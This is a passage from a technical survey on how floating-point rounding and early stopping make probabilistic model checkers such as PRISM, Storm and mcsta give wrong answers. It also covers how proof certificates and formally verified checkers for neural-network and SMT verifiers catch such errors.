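Interval iteration, which Haddad and Monmege proposed in 2014, runs value iteration twice. One run starts from 0 and the other from 1, so the true probability always lies between their values. The tool stops when the two values are close enough and returns the midpoint. In the crash example, the first round gives the interval from 10^−7 to 1 − 10^−7, so the answer is clearly still unknown.

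The upper values converge to the true probabilities only under certain conditions. First, the tool has to assign 0 to every state that can't reach the target. Otherwise the shutdown state in the example, whose only successor is itself, would keep its upper value of 1 forever. The tool can find these states by searching the model's graph, without numerical calculation.

MDPs have a second obstacle, the end component, which is a set of states in which some policy can stay forever. Suppose a state offers the actions "wait", which changes nothing, and "go", which reaches the target with probability 0.5. Each update sets the upper value u to the larger of u and 0.5, so it stays at 1. Tools solve this by replacing each end component with a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of the component. A fixed policy avoids the problem because a set of states that a Markov chain never leaves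 either leads to the target with certainty or can't reach it.

Expected costs have no natural upper bound to start from, whereas probabilities can't exceed 1. Quatmann and Katoen cite an earlier algorithm that computes an upper bound on expected costs by bounding how often the system can visit each state.

Interval iteration can be slow. Both tools needed about 300,000 rounds on the MDP whose answer is 0.75. Quatmann and Katoen's alternative, sound value iteration, tracks for each state the probability r of having reached the target within k steps and the probability u of still being undecided. The true answer is r plus u times the average chance of success from the states where the system might then be. That average lies between the smallest and largest values of r/(1 − u) over all undecided states.

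In the crash example, after one step, r is 10^−7 and 1 − u is 2·10^−7, so r/(1 − u) is 0.5. There is only one undecided state, so the smallest and largest values are equal and the method gives the exact answer after that step.

| Method, with precision 10^−6 | Rounds | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, absolute change | 1 | 0.0000001 |
| Value iteration, relative change | about 912,000 | 0.083 |
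| Interval iteration | about 66 million | 0.5, within 10^−6 |
| Sound value iteration | 1 | 0.5 |

Models with many undecided states gain much less. On practical benchmarks, Quatmann and Katoen measured an average speed-up of about 20%.

*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) describes another variant, which runs ordinary value iteration, guesses that the true values lie only slightly above the result, and tests the guess with one more round. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. In the crash example, one round turns a guess u into u + 10^−7·(1 − 2u), which is higher than u whenever u is below 0.5. A guess just above 0.083 therefore fails the test, and the tool resumes value iteration with a stricter stopping rule.

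### Linear programming and policy iteration

Two other methods are exact in theory. Linear programming turns the equations into constraints and gives them to a solver such as Gurobi. Policy iteration starts with any policy, computes its values, switches to actions that look better under those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

*The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of MDPs on which both methods fail in floating-point arithmetic. From the start, the system enters one of two chains of n states, one ending in success and the other in failure. Each move forward has a 50% chance of sending it back to the start. The system can also jump at any time to success or failure, with equal probability. Always jumping succeeds with probability 1/2. The best policy jumps only from the last state before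 failure and otherwise moves forward, which succeeds with probability 2/3.

For n = 20, ordinary value iteration in Storm and in another model checker, mcsta, returned 0.500. With default settings, the solvers Gurobi and HiGHS gave the right answer only up to n = 18 and n = 22 respectively, and Storm's policy iteration only up to n = 20. For larger n, all three also returned about 1/2.

The linear-programming errors arise because solvers accept solutions that violate constraints by no more than a set tolerance. If the solver assigns the start a value of exactly 1/2 and works out the other values from that, it violates one constraint, by 2^−(n+1). For n = 18, this is about 0.0000019, which is more than Gurobi's default tolerance of 0.000001. For n = 19, it is about 0.00000095, so Gurobi accepts the wrong solution. This formula predicts where both solvers fail at all six tolerances that Hartmanns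 and colleagues tried. A stricter tolerance helps, but none is strict enough for every model. Even at 10^−9, the strictest setting Gurobi allows, the answers were right only up to n = 28.

Policy iteration can return a wrong probability even if the solver it uses meets its stated precision. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise fails. A second action succeeds with probability 10^−6, fails with probability 10^−6, and otherwise returns to the same choice. Repeating the second action eventually succeeds with probability 0.5. But if the current policy uses the first action, taking the second action once and then following that policy succeeds with probability only 0.1000008. A solver with a permitted error of 10^−6 may value the first action at 0.100001, in which case policy iteration keeps that action and reports about 0.1 instead of 0.5.

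### A sound algorithm with a wrong verdict

Sound value iteration and its relatives come with guarantees that assume exact arithmetic. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, tested what happens without it. The test model, adapted from earlier work, has no loops, and its maximum probability of reaching the target is

½ + γ^(n+2).

With γ = 10^−6 and n = 1, this is ½ + 10^−18. Double-precision numbers just above 0.5 are about 10^−16 apart, so the one nearest the true value is 0.5. The property to check, that the probability is at most ½ under every policy, is false, so an answer of "true" is a false proof.

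| Tool and setting | Answer |
|---|---|
| PRISM 4.7, default | true (wrong) |
| PRISM 4.7, interval iteration, precision 10^−11 or looser | false (right) |
| PRISM 4.7, interval iteration, precision 10^−12 or stricter | true (wrong) |
| PRISM 4.7, exact fractions | false (right) |
| Storm 1.6.4, default | true (wrong) |
| Storm 1.6.4, with the option "--sound" | true (wrong) |
| Storm 1.6.4, with the option "--exact" | false (right) |
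| mcsta 3.1, interval iteration | true (wrong) |
| mcsta 3.1, sound or optimistic value iteration, or linear programming | true (wrong) |

PRISM gave the right answer at a looser precision setting but the wrong one at a tighter setting. The right answer may have been luck, if PRISM stopped early and the value it compared with ½ was slightly too high. mcsta reported that the probability lay between 0.5 and 0.5, an interval that looks exact but excludes the true value.

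A sound tool should answer "unknown" when its interval contains values on both sides of the limit. Hartmanns found that none of the three tools appeared to check for this.

An error of 10^−18 is harmless in itself, since engineers rarely know a model's transition probabilities to more than a few digits. But an error of this size can arise even when the model contains no tiny probabilities. With γ = 0.01 and n = 7, the difference is again 10^−18, and long chains of retries with ordinary probabilities are common in models of communication protocols. Hartmanns also notes that a tiny change in one probability can greatly change the overall result, as in some random walks where forward and backward moves are almost equally likely.

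### Rounding outwards, and what it costs

Hartmanns's repair applies outward rounding to every operation in interval iteration. The tool also keeps the model's transition probabilities as exact fractions, because converting them to floating point can introduce rounding errors. When it does convert them, it rounds down for the lower values and up for the upper ones. It then returns the whole interval instead of the midpoint. On the test model, every version of mcsta with this repair correctly answered "unknown".

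Outward rounding can also stop the bounds from meeting. In the crash example, each iteration narrows the gap by less than the one before, until the improvement is smaller than the spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers and rounding cancels it. In double precision, this happens when the bounds are still roughly a billionth apart. If a user requested a precision of 10^−12, the algorithm would never finish, so the repaired version stops when no value changes and returns an interval wider than requested.

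The extra running time comes largely from switching the processor's rounding mode. If the tool switches twice per state in each round, a model with a million states needs two billion switches over a thousand rounds. Updating all the lower values first and then all the upper ones reduces this to 2,000, but changes the order in which the program reads memory, which can affect its speed. Newer processors with the AVX-512 instruction set avoid the switches because each instruction can specify its own rounding direction.

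Programming languages complicate the repair. Java, C# and Python give no control over rounding, so Hartmanns had to write the new algorithms in C, although the rest of mcsta is in C#. The C compiler can also move a calculation to the wrong side of a rounding-mode switch, which would undo the protection without warning, so Hartmanns inspected the compiled machine code by hand. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) went further in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* and produced a machine-verified implementation.

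### Wrong long-run distributions in PRISM

Some requirements concern the share of time a system spends in each state over the long run. These shares form the system's stationary distribution. An engineer might want a controller to spend less than 1% of its time outside a safe temperature range. PRISM computes the shares with the power method, which starts from some distribution over the states and repeatedly computes the distribution one step later. It stops when a step barely changes the distribution, so, like value iteration, it can stop before it is close to the correct answer.

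Suppose a machine switches from state A to state B with probability 10^−7 per step and from B to A with probability 2·10^−7. In the long run, it spends two thirds of its time in A. If the calculation starts with a probability of one half for each state, the first step moves a net probability of only 5·10^−8 from B to A. With a threshold of 10^−6, the method stops after that step and reports about one half for each state.

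Meggendorfer (2023), in *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions*, found this error in PRISM on a chain with four states:

| State | Correct share | PRISM's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2/9 | 1/3 |

These results come from PRISM's "explicit" engine, which stopped immediately. The default engine reached the right answer after about 100 million rounds, but on a slightly different chain it also stopped immediately with a wrong result.

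A distribution has no equivalent of setting every value to 1, so a second calculation can't start from above. Meggendorfer instead gives the system one point for each step it spends in a chosen state and computes the expected total after more and more steps. The latest increase in this total depends on the starting state, and the true long-run share of time spent in the chosen state always lies between the smallest and largest increases. For a group of states that can all reach one another, these two bounds eventually converge, if necessary after a small change to the chain that removes any periodic behaviour.

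The sound method isn't always slower. Meggendorfer combined it with sampling so that the program could skip parts of the model that the system rarely visits. The program took 1 second on one network-protocol model, where PRISM took 99, but 64 seconds on another benchmark, where PRISM took 4.9.

### How often the tools are wrong

In 2019 QComp, the competition for these tools, counted answers as correct if their relative error was at most one in a thousand, and let tools use ordinary value iteration. *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, the 2020 report by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, acknowledges that these rules penalised tools whose slower algorithms guaranteed the required precision. The 2020 edition, with 100 problems, therefore had separate tracks for different guarantees. The table leaves out the tracks without a firm guarantee, in which tools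 switched to unsound algorithms and made more errors.

| Required guarantee | Largest relative error allowed | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|
| Exact result | 0 | Storm 0 |
| Exact method, in floating point | 10^−14 | mcsta 9, Storm 3, Storm without automatic settings 7 |
| Always within the allowed error | 10^−6 | mcsta, PET, PRISM and Storm 0, Storm without automatic settings 1 |
| Within the allowed error 95% of the time | 0.05 | PRISM 1, Stamina 1, Storm without automatic settings 1 |

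Some errors may have gone unnoticed because not every problem had a reference answer. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) reports on the next edition, which turned to newer kinds of verification problems.

The 2026 guide by Hartmanns and colleagues gives more recent counts. They selected 80 problems, 71 of which had a reference answer, and counted a result as incorrect if it was off by more than one part in a thousand.

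| Algorithm | Wrong results in Storm | Wrong results in mcsta |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | 5 | 7 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 0 | 2 |
| Sound value iteration | 0 | 13 |
| Interval iteration | 0 | 12 |
| Value iteration with exact fractions | 0 | not available |

Ordinary value iteration gave 79 answers in Storm, at least 6% of which were wrong. In mcsta, two of the sound algorithms did worse than the unsound one. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect that at least some of these errors come from a bug in the code that merges end components. Such a bug can change the model before the iteration starts, and the upper and lower values may then converge on the correct answer for the altered model instead of the original.

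The difference between the columns also shows why it helps to run the same algorithm in two independent programs, which Hartmanns and colleagues did to reduce the influence of implementation flaws. This resembles differential testing on a fixed set of problems. Neither QComp nor the guide generates new models automatically, the way fuzzers for SMT solvers generate new formulas. Models with known answers would be easy to produce, since the crash example and the two-chain model both have simple formulas for the true probability.

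Exact arithmetic made no errors in either comparison, but it is slow. In the guide, value iteration with exact fractions solved only 25 of the 80 problems within 15 minutes, while Storm's optimistic and interval iteration each solved 77.

### Checking a learned policy

The errors in QComp and the guide occurred on benchmark models, not on learned policies. Early stopping is unlikely to have affected the Frozen Lake results that Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb obtained for language models with Storm. Those policies fell into the water quickly and often, so the values would settle within a modest number of rounds.

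Better policies can be harder to check, because training a policy to avoid crashes makes a crash rarer in each step. If the task has no fixed end, the chain can become as slow as the one in the crash example. Slow chains also occur in practice. The guide includes 200 models from a system that estimates, during operation, how risky it is to keep going. Their many transitions back to the start make them numerically difficult in the same way as the two-chain model.

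The choice of algorithm matters most for such policies, and the default may be the wrong one. In Hartmanns's 2021 tests, PRISM used an unsound algorithm by default, and Storm users had to request a sound one. Budde and colleagues explain that developers may keep old defaults for compatibility even when they would choose differently today. The 2026 guide still describes variations of value iteration, which can be sound or unsound, as the default in every QComp tool. Engineers should therefore select a sound or exact method explicitly and record the choice with the result.

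Value iteration doesn't need a stopping rule when the property has a time limit. To compute the probability that the system crashes within a million steps, it runs for exactly a million rounds, and the result is exact apart from rounding. In the crash example, this probability is about 0.09. A time-limited probability is often closer to what the engineer needs to know, since no real system runs forever.

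Exact fractions don't remove every source of error when the policy chooses actions at random. The network computes the action probabilities in floating point, so the model checker computes an exact answer from rounded inputs. The other transition probabilities are usually estimates, and slow chains can be very sensitive to them. Doubling the crash probability per step from 10^−7 to 2·10^−7 would raise the probability of an eventual crash from 1/2 to 2/3, and detecting that difference would take many millions of observed steps.

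## Certificates that a separate program can check

Some of mcsta's wrong probabilities probably came from a bug outside the sound algorithms it ran. A better algorithm can't prevent that kind of error, but a check on each answer can catch it.

An engineer can check a reported violation by running the network, but can't check a bare "unsat" that way. Cordeiro and colleagues write that with a proof certificate, engineers need to verify only the proof checker, the program that checks the certificate, instead of the whole verifier.

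A counterexample is a single input to the network, but a certificate can be enormous. Isac, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) that a method that always produced certificates of manageable size would prove that NP = coNP, which would settle a major open problem. In practice, a certificate grows with the number of cases the verifier had to consider.

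### Farkas' lemma

Most certificates for ReLU networks rely on Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities. If a list of inequalities has no common solution, the lemma guarantees that someone can multiply each inequality by a number that is not negative and add up the results so that every variable cancels and a false statement remains, such as 0 ≤ −1. In symbols, the system Av ≤ b has no solution exactly when there is a vector y with

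y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

Here v contains the variables, each row of A contains the coefficients of one inequality, b contains the right-hand sides, and y contains the multipliers.

One direction holds because any v that satisfied every inequality would also satisfy their sum, 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible. A proof checker relies only on this direction. The other direction guarantees that a verifier can always find suitable multipliers when the inequalities contradict one another.

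### A proof with two leaves

A verifier can prove that y = ReLU(x) is at most 1.5 for x in [−1, 1] by showing that no x in this range gives y ≥ 1.5. ReLU is not linear, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases, which form the leaves of a small tree.

In the active case, x ≥ 0 and y = x. Three of the available inequalities are enough:

- x ≤ 1
- y − x ≤ 0
- −y ≤ −1.5

They add up to 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false. In the inactive case, x ≤ 0 and y = 0, and two inequalities are enough:

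- y ≤ 0
- −y ≤ −1.5

They add up to 0 ≤ −1.5, which is also false. The certificate consists of the split and the multipliers for each leaf, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1).

The checker confirms that the two cases are the two halves of a ReLU in the problem, that every inequality comes from the problem or the current case, and that the sums are correct. If the verifier had skipped the inactive case, the tree would be missing a branch and the checker would reject it. The checker would also catch the bug that Zhou and colleagues planted in α,β-CROWN, which made the verifier discard some subproblems.

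A verifier that computes in floating point may find multipliers that don't quite cancel the variables. With 0.999 instead of 1 for the second inequality of the active case, the sum is 0.001x − 0.001y ≤ −0.5. A strict checker would reject this, but a more flexible one can use the bounds on the remaining variables. If x is at least 0 and y is at most 100, the left side is at least −0.1, so the contradiction still holds.

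### Marabou's proof trees

Marabou splits on neurons and uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, on each case. Isac and colleagues modified it to record multipliers as it runs. One of their examples is a network that computes y = ReLU(−2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)), with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The task is to prove that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. In the leaf where both ReLUs are active, the recorded multipliers combine the network's equations into

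−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b = 0,

where b is the input of the second ReLU. Since x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1 and b is at least 0 in this case, the left side is at most −2 and can't equal 0.

Marabou may tighten the limits on its variables thousands of times in one run, and storing a separate proof for each step would take too much memory. It therefore keeps only two vectors of multipliers per variable, one for the current lower limit and one for the current upper limit, and replaces them when a limit tightens. Some tighter limits follow from the definition of the ReLU rather than from a linear equation. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The certificate includes these steps as lemmas, and the checker accepts a lemma only if it follows a rule on a fixed list.

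The tests used 45 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks with four properties each. Marabou returned "unsat" for 113 of the 180 queries. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to its running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the queries.

The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query. If each leaf stores one eight-byte number for each of the network's 300 ReLUs, an average certificate takes up about 30 megabytes, roughly 600 times the size of the network's parameters in single precision.

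The check failed for 77 leaves across 16 queries because their multipliers didn't produce a contradiction. Isac and colleagues attribute this mainly to rounding in Marabou, and suspect that one query with many failures contained very small coefficients. They passed the 77 leaves to the SMT solver cvc5, which proved each unsatisfiable in under 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right even though some of its certificates were wrong. With this repair, engineers also have to trust cvc5, unless it supplies a proof that the checker can examine.

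For the experiments, Isac and colleagues also turned off several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds because Marabou could not yet record proof steps for them. The 5.7% probably doesn't include the resulting slowdown. Preprocessing stayed on, but it runs before the recording starts, so the certificate begins with the simplified problem. If preprocessing changed the problem's meaning, as Z3's faulty XNOR rule did, the checker would not detect the error.

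The method is also limited to piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU. Its certificates therefore do not cover the Tanh and transformer networks on which SoundnessBench exposed false proofs from the 2023 version of Marabou.

### A checker that comes with a proof

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can make it accept an invalid certificate. Suppose the right-hand sides at a leaf add up to 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 − 0.5. The true total is 0.5, which is not a contradiction. Adding from left to right in double precision gives −0.5, so the checker would wrongly accept the leaf.

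Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, describe a replacement that uses exact arithmetic. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could write the checker in it and prove, about the same code, that if the checker accepts a tree, the problem at its root has no solution.

The proof works up the tree. At a leaf, it uses the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, which took nearly 200 lines to prove in Imandra. At a split, it shows that any solution to the parent problem also solves at least one of the two child problems, so if neither child has a solution, the parent has none. The result still depends on Imandra being correct.

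The table gives average times per query.

| Benchmark | Certificates checked | Marabou finds the proof | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision avoidance, 137 ReLUs | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation, 32 ReLUs | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates. The Imandra checker was roughly 8,000 times slower than the C++ one on the first benchmark and 900 times slower on the second. It took more than four times as long as Marabou took to find the proofs. Desmartin and colleagues think part of the delay comes from storing vectors as lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow to use.

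They also left out certificates of five megabytes or more and disabled the proofs of ReLU lemmas. By the estimate above, an average ACAS Xu certificate would be about six times this size limit. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), an earlier paper on the project, describes faster modes. Some of these accept parts of a proof without checking them, so an error in an unchecked part can still lead to a false proof.

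### Certificates for the fastest verifiers

The ordinary versions of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two leading verifiers that run on graphics processors, return "unsat" without a certificate. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that producing one slows a verifier down because the proofs take up a lot of memory and the verifier has to switch off any optimisation whose steps can't be recorded in the proof. Both are serious problems for tools that get their speed from processing many subproblems at once in a graphics processor's limited memory.

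Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, save memory by leaving out the multipliers. Their format, called APTP, records only which neurons are active or inactive at each leaf. In their example, a network with four hidden neurons has a tree with four leaves:

- Neuron 4 is inactive.
- Neuron 4 is active and neuron 2 is inactive.
- Neurons 4, 2 and 1 are active.
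- Neurons 4 and 2 are active and neuron 1 is inactive.

The four neurons have 16 possible combinations of states. The leaves cover eight, four, two and two of these, so together they cover all 16. For each leaf, the checker reads the weights from the network's ONNX file, builds a MILP problem and uses Gurobi to determine whether it has a solution. The checker has about 800 lines of Python, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines.

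Duong and colleagues adapted both verifiers to produce these certificates. They tested 400 problems on 16 networks with up to 3,920 neurons and allowed 1,000 seconds per problem for finding and checking the proof. NeuralSAT with the new checker finished 363 problems, compared with 70 for Marabou with its own checker. Part of this difference comes from the verifiers rather than the checkers, since the time limit includes the search for the proof.

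NeuralSAT's trees were smaller than α,β-CROWN's, with an average of 95 leaves compared with 230, but each leaf was harder to check. Checking a NeuralSAT leaf involved an average of 601 neurons whose state was still open, compared with 414 for α,β-CROWN, which makes each leaf a substantial verification problem in itself. In the extreme case, a tree with a single leaf and no splits is a valid certificate for any true property, but Gurobi then has to do the whole proof.

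The checker would catch a mistake in the verifier's bounds, because it doesn't use them, but it would not catch an error in Gurobi. Duong and colleagues assume that the solver is correct and suggest running several solvers as a safeguard. That would be worthwhile, because rounding in Gurobi contributed to MIPVerify's false proofs.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, takes the opposite approach and stores every multiplier as an exact fraction. Gokavarapu also uses multipliers to prove bounds directly, without looking for a contradiction. For example, take the neurons z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 3/4) and z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 3/4), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Each ReLU lies on or below a sloping line, z ≤ x/4. The available inequalities are:

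- x₁ ≤ 1, with multiplier 1/4
- x₂ ≤ 1, with multiplier 1/4
- z₁ − x₁/4 ≤ 0, with multiplier 1
- z₂ − x₂/4 ≤ 0, with multiplier 1

Multiplying and adding gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1/2 for every permitted input, without any splits. Fast verifiers already use sloping lines like these to compute their bounds, and Gokavarapu argues that the verifiers could export the multipliers. But the exact checker requires the coefficients to match perfectly, so a tool would first have to turn its rounded multipliers into suitable fractions.

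Gokavarapu also proves that any contradiction can be shown with at most d + 1 inequalities, where d is the number of variables, however many inequalities the verifier generates. This limits the size of a leaf but not the number of leaves. The paper demonstrates the method on small examples, and its companion, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), outlines a plan to test a verifier on competition benchmarks.

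Other researchers are trying to reduce the overhead of proofs for existing tools. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports algorithms that shrink proofs by 37% to 82% on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. A proof can also speed up the verifier's search. *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses the proof of a contradiction to identify which combination of neuron states caused it, so the verifier can skip that combination elsewhere in the search tree.

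### Proofs from SMT solvers

SMT solvers could produce certificates before neural network verifiers did. Their proofs combine steps about numbers with steps about "and" and "or". Take the earlier formula (x > 3 or y > 3) and x + y < 2, with x and y both at least 0. A proof that it has no solution can have three steps:

1. The conditions x > 3, y ≥ 0 and x + y < 2 contradict one another, because they add up to 0 < −1.
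2. The conditions y > 3, x ≥ 0 and x + y < 2 do so for the same reason.
3. The formula requires x > 3 or y > 3, and both are impossible.

The first two steps are Farkas certificates. The third is purely Boolean and replaces the tree of cases in Marabou's proofs.

Purely Boolean problems have established proof formats, such as DRAT. Duong and colleagues list Z3, veriT, MathSAT5, SMTInterpol and cvc5 as SMT solvers that can produce proofs. They also cite Alethe, a proposed common format, and Carcara, a checker for it.

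Certificate coverage depends on the type of data, because each type needs its own proof rules. Farkas multipliers are enough for linear arithmetic on real numbers, but not for bit vectors or strings. Duong and colleagues cite a separate project for checking Z3's bit-vector proofs and a string solver that comes with its own correctness proof. An engineer therefore has to find out whether the solver can produce a complete proof for the kind of formula in question.

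Unlike Marabou's certificates, an SMT proof can also cover the simplification done before the search. If Z3 had recorded its wrong simplification of the three-argument XNOR as a proof step, a checker with the correct rules would have rejected that step. But if the solver doesn't record its simplifications, the certificate doesn't cover the simplification code, where OpFuzz found many of its bugs.

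### Certificates for probabilities

A probabilistic model checker can certify its answer with far less data than a case tree contains. For the earlier system that is equally likely to crash or shut down safely in each step, a certificate that the probability of an eventual crash is at most u only has to contain the number u. The checking program applies the test that optimistic value iteration uses for its guesses, and accepts u as an upper limit if one more round doesn't raise it. The true value, 0.5, passes and the wrong answer of 10^−7 fails, so an engineer who had required a certificate would not have accepted the false claim that the system crashes less than once in a million runs. The check takes one round, however many rounds the tool needed to find the answer.

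For a larger Markov chain, the certificate contains one such number per state. Lower limits need extra evidence, because a state that only leads back to itself, like the shutdown state, would pass the same kind of test with a false value of 1. The certificate can also store a distance to the target for each state that has a positive lower limit. The checker then confirms that each of these states can move to one with a shorter distance.

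In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) developed certificates based on this kind of reasoning for probabilities and expected rewards in every finite Markov decision process. They extended Storm to produce the certificates and report little overhead. They also proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that the certificates are sound, and built a formally verified checker. They used it to formally certify, for the first time, the reference results in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of models. Developers can use such results as ground truth when testing other tools.

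These certificates are much simpler mainly because the model checker already has a complete list of states, though that list can be very large. A neural network verifier has to cover a continuous range of inputs, so it must first divide that range into cases.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate proves a statement about the problem the checker receives, which may not be the problem the engineer had in mind. If a verifier makes the average-pooling mistake found in auto_LiRPA while translating the network into equations, a checker that receives the finished equations will accept a valid proof about the wrong network. The theorem about the Imandra checker has this limit because it starts from the equations and bounds. The APTP checker builds its own equations from the ONNX file, so it could expose the mistake if it supported average pooling, but its parser and its encoding of each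 layer can also contain bugs.

The checker should also read the property from the original source rather than from the verifier. One verifier tested by Troxell and colleagues checked nine possible misclassifications but returned only the result for the last. A checker that read the original property would require a proof for all nine. If the verifier passed on only the last condition, the checker would accept the incomplete proof.

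No checker can determine whether the engineer wrote down the right property. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) divides the safety proof for a complete system into three parts. The first proves a property of the network, the second carries it over to the real quantities that the network's inputs and outputs represent, and the third uses that result to show that the whole program is safe. The paper's example is a car whose network controls its acceleration to avoid hitting the car in front. A certificate from a neural network verifier covers only the first part.

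Mistakes in the second part are easy to make because networks usually receive scaled inputs. Suppose a car's software maps distances of 0 to 100 metres onto the range −1 to 1, and the network must brake whenever the car in front is within 50 metres. The property should then cover inputs from −1 to 0, but an engineer who believes the scale runs to 200 metres would write −1 to −0.5. The certificate would pass every check but would not cover distances between 25 and 50 metres.

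These certificates describe the network as a function on real numbers, so rounding in the car's computer may still produce an output that a certificate rules out.

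## Verifiers that are themselves proved correct

Proof certificates require a verifier to produce evidence for every verdict and a second program to check it. The alternative is to prove once that the verifier's code is correct, so its verdicts need no certificates. A proof of the algorithm alone is not enough. Kohlen and colleagues point out that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has a small omission, which causes problems on only one of 78 models in a public benchmark set. They also note that the model checker mcsta's implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards failed to converge on some inputs.

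### From a theorem to a program

Kohlen and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to build a verified version of interval iteration, the algorithm that narrows upper and lower bounds on a probability. In a proof assistant, people write definitions, theorems and the main steps of each proof, and the computer fills in and checks the details.

They first proved that the algorithm works on real numbers. One round of updates turns valid lower limits into valid lower limits, and the same holds for upper limits, so the true probability always stays between them. The limits also converge. Let η be the smallest transition probability in the model, and suppose the system always has some chance of finishing within I steps, whatever the policy does. After n·I rounds, the gap between the limits is then at most

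(1 − η^I)^n.

In the earlier example of a system that crashes or shuts down, each with probability 10^−7 per step, η is 10^−7 and I is 1. The formula guarantees a gap below 10^−6 after about 138 million rounds, roughly twice as many as the algorithm needs.

Proving fast low-level code correct in a single step would be very hard. Kohlen and colleagues used stepwise refinement instead. They wrote a series of increasingly detailed versions and proved, for each one, that it returns only results that the version before it allows:

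1. The specification asks for two numbers per state, with the true probability between them.
2. An algorithm on real numbers starts from 0 and 1, repeats the update, and may stop after any round.
3. A more detailed version stores the model in arrays and uses floating-point numbers.
4. The final version is in LLVM code, a low-level language that many compilers use as an intermediate step.

The LLVM code therefore meets the specification. A tool called sepref automates much of the translation, using a library of replacements already proved correct. For example, it can replace halving a whole number with shifting its binary digits one place to the right, which turns 101 (5) into 10 (2).

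Being able to stop after any round simplifies the later proofs. The limits are valid after every round, so rounding errors in the stopping test can make the interval wider than requested but never wrong.

### Rounding inside the proof

A proof about real numbers no longer applies once a program rounds them. Estimating the size of every rounding error would be laborious, so Kohlen and colleagues require only that each floating-point number lie on the safe side of the real number it replaces. A lower limit of 0.3 may become 0.29 but not 0.31. They prove that each operation in the program preserves this relationship.

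Multiplying two lower limits doesn't always give a lower limit for the product. For example, −2 is a lower limit for 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower limit for 1 × 1. Multiplication is therefore restricted to nonnegative numbers, which is enough for probabilities. Taking a minimum is safe even when rounding makes the program pick the wrong argument. If the program has 4 as a lower limit for 5 and 3 as a lower limit for 6, it returns 3, which is still a lower limit for the true minimum of 5.

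The final theorem is about the LLVM program. If the input is a well-formed model whose end components another program has already merged, the two result arrays hold lower and upper bounds on the true probability for every state. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bounds meet, because rounding can stop them early, so the program also has a maximum number of iterations.

In tests on 49 problems with between one million and 100 million states, the limits always came within 10^−6 of each other. The verified code was about as fast as mcsta's two unverified versions, one in C# with ordinary rounding and one in C with directed rounding. It used about 20% more memory than the C# version. Earlier verified implementations for such models used exact arithmetic and were too slow to be competitive.

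### The unverified code around it

The verified program uses the same arrays as mcsta, so Kohlen and colleagues could substitute it for the old code without converting the whole model on every run. Users keep all of mcsta's other features, and developers can replace further parts one at a time.

The transition probabilities still need converting, and the code that does this is unverified. mcsta stores each probability as a fraction of two 64-bit whole numbers. The connecting code converts both to double precision and divides twice, rounding down for a lower limit and up for an upper limit. But whole numbers above 2^53 can't all be represented exactly in double precision. For example, the fraction (2^53 + 1)/2^54 is slightly more than one half. If the conversion uses ordinary rounding, the numerator becomes 2^53, and both divisions give exactly 0.5. The two limits then exclude the true probability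 before the verified code starts. Few models contain such fractions, but the theorem doesn't rule out the error they cause.

The step that merges end components matters more. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect that a bug in this step caused some of mcsta's wrong answers in their 2026 comparison. If such a bug alters the model, the verified program will compute correct limits for the wrong model. Researchers have verified code that finds end components, and Kohlen and colleagues plan to verify the merging too.

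### A robustness certifier written in Dafny

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, verified a tool that certifies robustness with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's scores can change. They started from an earlier certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues, in which they found three flaws:

- The code added 10^−9 to a vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. For layers with small weights, this made the computed Lipschitz constant far too low.
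- When the code compared the winning label with the others, it ignored any label that tied with the winner. An input that gives every label the same score therefore counted as robust at every radius, although it lies exactly on the decision boundary.
- For extremely small weights, rounding reduced the Lipschitz constant to 0.

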